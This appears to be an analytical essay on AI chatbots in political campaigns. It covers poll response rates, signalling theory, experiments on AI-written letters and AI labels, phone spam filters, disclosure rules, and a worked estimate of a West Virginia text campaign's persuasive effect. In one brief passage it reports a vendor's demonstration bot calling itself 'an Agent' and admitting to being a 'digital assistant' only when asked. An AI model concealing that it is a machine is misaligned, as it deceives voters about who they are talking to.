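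Pollsters ended up paying much more for each interview, and Pew moved most of its American polling online. But several Pew studies found little relationship between response rates and accuracy, which suggests that the people who still answer hold much the same political views as the people who don't. One exception was volunteering, which polls overestimate even after the usual statistical corrections. A campaign might find that the people who still reply to it are also unusually civic-minded, and in the chatbot experiments by Lin and colleagues, people who were more involved in politics were persuaded less.

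Phones can now also screen calls. Students at Montana State University Billings, who run an annual poll of the state, used to complete about two interviews per hour each. In 2026 they completed one, and often reached voicemail or an automated screener instead of a voter, according to KTVQ's *AI call screening is making polling harder*. Each interview therefore took about twice as much labour, though this is one university in one year. A national poll in January 2026 tried to reach 86,000 voters with more than 188,000 calls or texts and got 1,625 interviews, according to a method note copied by a forum user, Postimo. About 1.9 percent of those voters were interviewed, close to the 1.7 percent who talked to Ace Parsi's chatbot in West Virginia.

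### When effort stops being informative

People also judge how much a sender cares by the effort the sender has made. Suppose writing to a legislator takes an hour that is worth $20 to the writer. Someone who would pay $30 to be heard writes the letter, and someone who would pay only $5 doesn't, so a legislator who gets 100 letters can infer that 100 people care a lot. If a program can write the letter for 10 cents, both people send one, and the legislator can't tell them apart. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. It works only while it is too expensive for people who care less to send.

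In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how language models changed the value of written proposals on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small jobs. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job and how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models were common, employers valued a proposal tailored one standard deviation better than average as much as a bid $26 lower, when bids ran from $30 to $250. This was reasonable because tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the programmer would finish the job. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the job would be finished. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

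Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of programmers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These results come from a model, not from observed changes in hiring.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) observed employers adapting on the same site. After the site gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 52 percent. It fell immediately, and by more among experienced employers. Employers relied more on work histories, which are harder for a program to write for an applicant.

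Employers probably adapt faster than voters because they have money at stake and see hundreds of proposals. Legislators' offices also read a lot of mail, but an early test found little sign that they could recognize emails written by a machine. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes the test, in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators in 2020. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the others. Overall, reply rates differed by just 2 percent. They did not differ significantly on guns, health and education, but the machine's emails got about 4 percent fewer replies on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. One legislator became suspicious because a "Rebecca Johnson" claimed to be a single father.

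The experiment shows that legislators couldn't tell which letters came from a machine. They had little reason in 2020 to suspect that any did, so the experiment doesn't show that they had begun to discount their mail. Kreps and Kriner expect legislators to do so, and suggest that they rely more on polls and town meetings. Cheap polls now have a similar problem. Pew Research Center's *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (2026) describes fake respondents, some of them AI-enabled bots, getting into surveys that anyone can join. Better polls have become much more expensive, and town meetings still require people to turn up.

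How long a chatbot's persuasive advantage lasts depends on why it persuades. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell whether people respond to the facts an AI model states or to the number of them. If people respond to the number, long lists of facts should lose their force, as tailored cover letters did, once every campaign can produce one in a second. If the facts themselves persuade people, the advantage should last longer, at least until voters have heard most of them.

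### Messages with an AI label

So far, voters who read a message from a machine haven't discounted it for that reason. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-known policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no information about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

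The AI label made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the data are consistent with a loss of up to about 18 percent of the average change in support. The AI label did 1.0 point worse than the human label (interval −2.9 to 0.8). Older people reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. The study ran in July 2024, and Gallegos and colleagues warn that reactions may change as people become more familiar with AI.

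This fits the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which a chatbot did equally well whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a teacher. Earlier studies look less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes one study in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as AI, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages labelled that way. But these results are ratings, not measured changes of opinion.

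People object to political outreach by AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read about a campaign on the opposite side of that issue that wanted to talk to them through a human or a chatbot, either to inform or to persuade them.

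| Effect of a chatbot instead of a human, on 7-point scales | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in the last row. People thought worse of the chatbot and of whoever had sent it, but were no less willing to talk to it.

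Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness was already too low to fall much. That isn't very convincing, because willingness averaged 3.6 and 3.8 on a scale that goes down to 1, and an open attempt to persuade did lower it in Britain. People there who usually avoid political conversations also reacted more favourably to the chatbot, which supports Alter's point about voters who don't want to talk to a canvasser.

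The two experiments measure different things, so their results are compatible. A label doesn't seem to weaken a message that somebody is already reading. The harsher judgements concern whether campaigns should do this and whether people want to hear from them again. The effect per engaged person in the earlier formula could therefore stay the same while the engagement rate fell from one campaign to the next. That would hurt other campaigns too, because people said they would avoid campaign contact in general. But participants only read a description, and people who say they would avoid campaigns may still read their texts. The sender was also always an opponent, so the results provide little evidence about a campaign texting its own supporters.

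### Filters and disclosure rules

Filters save people from having to ignore each message themselves. Greenwood (2026) argues in *The Spam Folder Is Coming for Political Texts* that phone carriers built spam filters partly because voters hate political calls. Apple's iOS 26 can ask unknown callers to state their name before the phone rings. It can also move texts from unknown numbers to a separate list without notifying the owner, as Infobae's *Tu iPhone enviará mensajes más rápido con esta nueva opción* (2026) explains. Owners can choose to get notifications for texts the phone identifies as coming from a real person, which gives campaigns a reason to make their chatbots sound human.

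These filters don't seem to have hurt campaigns much yet. Campaigns & Elections' *What iOS 26 Actually Means for Campaign Calls and Texts* reports that Apple's filters are off by default, and that replies and opt-outs stayed at their earlier levels for the next six months. The figures come from CampaignHQ, which has an interest in the result because it runs such calls and texts. A small effect would be easy to miss. If 10 percent of voters turned the filter on and never replied again, a reply rate of 1.5 percent would fall to 1.35 percent. Detecting that would take about 98,000 texts before the change and as many after it. If Apple turned the filter on for everyone, far more voters might suddenly stop seeing the texts, even though their attitudes hadn't changed.

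Filters also catch messages that people might want. Some filters have marked survey calls for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as spam, and only about one in ten people who saw such a warning said they had answered. Some pollsters, like spammers, keep changing their phone numbers to avoid being blocked.

Software that looks for machine-written text makes similar mistakes. Kreps and Kriner mention accuracy close to 90 percent. Suppose a legislator gets 10,000 emails, 1,000 of them from machines, and the software correctly identifies 90 percent of each kind. It flags 900 machine emails and 900 real ones, so half the flagged emails come from constituents. Checking that a writer lives in the district avoids this problem, but it doesn't prove that she wrote the email or cares much about it.

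Disclosure rules would let people know whether they are talking to a person or a machine. CBS News reports that most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with AI. Members of Congress introduced two labelling bills in 2023. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to label AI-generated content, and a separate 2024 regulation covers the transparency and targeting of political advertising.

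Some campaigns voluntarily disclose that they use chatbots. Parsi's tells voters at the start of a conversation that they are texting with one. Others are vaguer. A demonstration bot from the vendor Convos.ai first called itself "an Agent" of the campaign and identified itself as a "digital assistant" only when a reporter asked whether it was a campaign worker.

Evidence from labels suggests that disclosure would not make a message less convincing, but it could still help people decide whether to reply. A standard label could also let phones sort texts more accurately than they could without one. Campaigns that only want to inform voters may lose the most from disclosure. In the experiments by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, people who expected information from a human judged the contact fairly favorably, and replacing the human with a chatbot reduced their goodwill more. An openly persuasive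 campaign had less goodwill to lose, especially in Britain.

### Signs that adaptation has begun

Reply rates can fall because messages crowd each other out, or because campaigns that once texted only their most likely supporters start to text everyone. A clearer sign of adaptation would be if the total number of conversations fell while campaigns sent more messages. Campaigns and vendors would have to pool their records to show this, and none of them has much reason to publish a decline.

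A researcher could test for fatigue by sending randomly chosen voters a chatbot's text every week for ten weeks and sending others none. Both groups would then receive the same text from a human volunteer on a new number. If the group that got the weekly texts replied less often, the chatbot would have made voters less responsive to other senders. Detecting a fall in the reply rate from 1.5 to 1.2 percent would take about 23,000 people per group. At 4 cents a text, sending all the messages would cost about $11,000.

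This would measure how texts affect the people who get them. It would miss adaptation that spreads through news coverage or a change in phone settings, because those would reach both groups. Researchers could detect that adaptation by sending an identical text to a new random sample every few months and tracking the replies.

Measuring resistance among people who do engage requires a different test, and better chatbots could hide that resistance. If audiences became 20 percent harder to persuade while models became 25 percent more persuasive, the measured effect wouldn't change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Researchers would need to keep an old model, or a fixed set of messages, and test it on new people each year. They could start with Gallegos and colleagues' four messages. If readers have begun to discount what machines write, these messages should now persuade them less with an AI label than without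 one.

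## A worked assessment of a text-message campaign

Ace Parsi's campaign in West Virginia got about 400 chatbot conversations from its 23,000 texts. Nobody has measured how much those conversations changed anyone's opinion. We can make a rough estimate by combining the campaign's own counts with effects from experiments, but using each number requires an assumption.

| Input | Value | Source | Assumption |
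|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 23,000 | The campaign | Each text went to a different person and arrived |
| Engagement rate | 1.7% (400 conversations) | The campaign | The conversations were like those in the experiments |
| Effect per conversation | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | Paid British participants discussing policies | Unpaid Americans discussing a candidate respond the same way |
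| Effect ten months later | 1.9 points for AI, 0.4 for humans | The same participants | Opinions fade equally fast in West Virginia |
| Effect on people who don't reply | 0 | None | The text itself neither persuades nor annoys |

With the AI effect, the average shift across everyone who got a text is

*(400 / 23,000) × 12.9 ≈ 0.22 points*

on a 100-point scale, measured straight after the conversations. Ten months later it is 0.03 points. If human persuaders had held the same 400 conversations, the shift would have been about 0.13 points at first and less than 0.01 after ten months.

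Most campaigns don't need an effect to last ten months. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect of the election chatbots tested by Lin and colleagues remained after a month. In the tuition experiment, 57 percent remained after five weeks. If Parsi's texts went out about a month before the vote, those shares would leave an effect of 0.07 to 0.13 points on election day.

The 12.9-point estimate is probably too high for a text campaign, because the AI in the experiments sent long replies almost instantly. A second bot checks Vector's replies before they are sent, which delays them, according to CBS News, and Convos founder Tom Carroll told NPR in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that the era of the long political text is over. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write short messages slowly, its effect was 9.7 points. The subject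 of the messages matters even more. If a little-known challenger gets the 5 points that chatbots achieved in Canada and Poland, the immediate shift is 0.09 points instead of 0.22.

The result also depends heavily on the zero in the last row, because it applies to 22,600 people. If irritation at the text lowered each person's opinion of Parsi by 0.23 points, it would cancel the whole gain from the conversations. Stefanie Party, who lives in Cleveland, told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day and feels "super, super annoyed". But the text might also help a little by making an unfamiliar name more familiar.

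### What counts as a conversation

Vector says 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and according to NPR, 10 to 20 percent of those go on to ten or more texts. That means 0.5 to 2 percent of everyone who got a text reach ten or more. Parsi's 1.7 percent is inside that range, so his 400 conversations may have been long ones. The median conversation in the experiments had about 12 messages, counting both sides.

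But if the 400 includes everyone who replied, perhaps only 40 to 80 of them reached ten texts. If the others didn't change their minds at all, the immediate shift falls to between 0.02 and 0.04 points.

A larger campaign got a lower response rate. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to text voters it had identified as undecided. It texted more than 1.1 million people, and over 10,000 (about 0.9 percent) responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The group's candidate, Chris Taylor, won easily, but that isn't evidence that the chatbot helped. If each conversation made a person 12.9 percentage points more likely to vote for her, her support among everyone texted would rise by 0.12 points, and an experiment would need about 2.9 million voters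 in each group to detect that reliably.

### When labour runs out and when attention does

At the experiments' median of 14 minutes, 400 conversations would take about 93 hours, or under five hours each for twenty volunteers. Parsi's campaign had too few recipients who wanted to talk, so extra volunteers would have had nobody to talk to.

Vector's 35,000 conversations would take about 8,200 hours, or more than 200 volunteers each giving four hours a week for ten weeks. In general,

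*conversations held = the smaller of (texts × engagement rate) and (hours × 60 / 14)*

A campaign with 500 volunteer hours can hold about 2,100 conversations, and at Parsi's engagement rate it would need to send about 123,000 texts to start that many. If it sends fewer, the audience's attention is the limit, and switching from volunteers to AI raises the immediate effect from 7.3 points to 12.9, a factor of 1.8. If it sends enough texts to start 35,000 conversations, the volunteers can take only one in 16 of them, while the AI can take them all. The total immediate shift is then about 29 times larger with AI, and most of that gain comes from the added labour rather than better persuasion.

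Vector's total makes the shortage look larger than it is, because the firm works for more than one campaign. If 50 campaigns shared those conversations equally, each would need only about 160 hours. A volunteer can also answer one voter while waiting for another to type. The coached debaters spent less than nine minutes of each conversation on their own replies.

A campaign that gets too few replies can still use the hours a chatbot saves. At eight completed phone calls an hour, Parsi's 93 hours would be enough for about 750 calls, which is more than the chatbot's total conversations. Parsi told CBS News that his campaign planned to follow up the chats with human callers, and he personally called voters the software scored as strongly opposed to him.

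### Which factor has the most room

The table shows the result of changing one factor at a time, compared with the starting estimate for ten months later. The highest number of texts is based on a district where the campaign can text 500,000 voters.

| Factor | Start | Low | High | Result compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 23,000 | 23,000 | 500,000 | 1 to 22 times |
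| Engagement rate | 1.7% | 0.9% (Wisconsin) | 10% (Vector's highest claim) | 0.5 to 5.8 times |
| Effect per conversation | 12.9 points | 1.4 (US presidential race) | 19.5 (a 51% gain from training) | 0.1 to 1.5 times |
| Retention | 14% | 3% (low end after ten months) | 57% (vote after five weeks) | 0.2 to 4 times |

Reach has the most room to grow, as we would expect from Tappin's argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. The campaign could also buy it easily, since texting all 500,000 voters costs about $20,000 at 4 cents each. At the same engagement rate, this would produce about 8,700 conversations, which would take about 2,000 hours to hold. A chatbot becomes hard to replace at that volume. Sending more texts would reach more people, but the average shift per voter would stay small, at 0.22 points.

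The engagement rate has less room to rise than the table suggests. Vector's 10 percent includes anyone who responds, and Vector's own figures show that at most about 2 percent reach ten texts. If only long conversations have the full effect, Parsi may already be close to the limit.

Retention can rise fourfold just because the vote comes sooner. Any persuader can use that, so it isn't a reason to prefer a machine. The effect per conversation, where AI has its measured lead, could rise the least and fall the most. A campaign deciding whether to buy a better model should worry first about whether its voters will respond like the people in the experiments.

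### A chatbot people already consult

The calculation changes when people start the conversation themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025, and the number has grown since. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of these chatbots has a million users in a state, and one in ten asks it about a ballot measure before the vote. That makes 100,000 conversations without any texts. If each conversation shifts opinion by 12.9 points, the average shift across all million users is 1.3 points immediately and 0.19 after ten months, nearly six times the shift in Parsi's case.

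This calculation is also optimistic. Someone who asks a quick question may not stay for 14 minutes, and a chatbot that argued openly for one side might lose users to a rival. We also need to know what those users would have read instead, since a partisan website might have shifted their views just as much.

A campaign's bigger obstacle is still that it doesn't control the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the chatbot's supplier could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to its models. The worry in Restructured News' *Believe Me* is whether the systems people use to find information will be honest brokers.

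### Two readings of the same sums

Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez expect the totals to stay small. They argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that AI is more likely to reinforce what people already see and do than to transform it. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made a related argument in *Misinformation reloaded*, that producing more false news would change little because there was already far more online than people wanted, and the cost of reaching people would remain the main constraint. Parsi's campaign fits this view well, since 98 percent of the people it texted never had a conversation.

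The best reply is that a conversation is more than extra content. In 2023, Simon and colleagues mentioned that chatbots might build relationships with people and then mislead them, but set the idea aside as entirely speculative. Campaigns have since shown that strangers will text with a chatbot, sometimes at length, although that is still far from a relationship. The argument about scarce attention is also much weaker for a chatbot that people open every day. Nyhan and colleagues partly allow for this, because they expect some of AI's largest political effects to come from governments that build their preferred narratives into the technology.

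Other researchers expect more persuasion because of the size of the experimental effects. David Rand said in 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* that political scientists tend to think opinions are really hard to change, and Scientific American reports that he thinks the chatbot results are evidence against this. If a program can give everyone an expert-level conversation for a few cents, and do so repeatedly, the old limits may have come more from the cost of good persuaders than from audiences.

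*When and Why is Persuasion Hard* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a search for information that will change someone's decision. It proves that finding a persuasive message is "NP-hard", which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. Once somebody supplies the message, however, it is easy to adopt. That could explain why human persuasion takes so much work, and why people can be persuaded by an argument they couldn't have found themselves. But the search is just as hard in principle for a machine, which can only apply more computing power to it. The proof also concerns what happens once a message arrives, and most of Parsi's voters never got that far.

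The strongest objection to the optimistic forecast is that nobody has shown that unpaid people come back for these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments found some of the large effects, call voluntary engagement a "critical bottleneck". Nobody has shown that a second conversation adds to the effect of the first either, and voters may grow tired of the texts.

For a campaign to raise average opinion across an electorate by one point, about 8 percent of voters must have had a conversation recently enough to still show its full effect of 12.9 points. If the campaign relies on the effect that remains after ten months, 53 percent must have had one. Text campaigns would need to more than quadruple Parsi's engagement rate to reach even 8 percent, so on present evidence Nyhan and colleagues look right about them. For everyday chatbots, 8 percent isn't implausible, but the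 conversations would all have to push opinion in the same direction.

### Errors that spoil these estimates

Small mistakes in the inputs matter less than a few errors that can change the answer severalfold:

- Applying the effect to everyone who got a text. That would give Parsi a shift of 12.9 points instead of 0.22, which is 57 times too much.
- Treating points on a scale as votes. If each point were a percentage point of the vote, 400 conversations would win about 52 votes. But Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the election chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. In the American experiment, stated support rose by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, which makes six to eight votes.
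- Using the most movable group to represent everybody. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* gives a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters who talked to the Harris chatbot, nearly three times one chatbot's effect across all the American participants.
- Forgetting the alternative. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial*, suggests always asking "Compared to what?" If Parsi's volunteers would otherwise have held the same 400 conversations, the AI added about 0.10 points. It gets credit for the full 0.22 only if those conversations would never have happened.
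- Choosing the best value for every factor at once. The four highest values in the sensitivity table multiply the result by more than 700, and the four lowest cut it to about a hundredth. A campaign that texts every voter in the district is unlikely to get its best engagement rate as well, because many of those voters will have no interest in the race.
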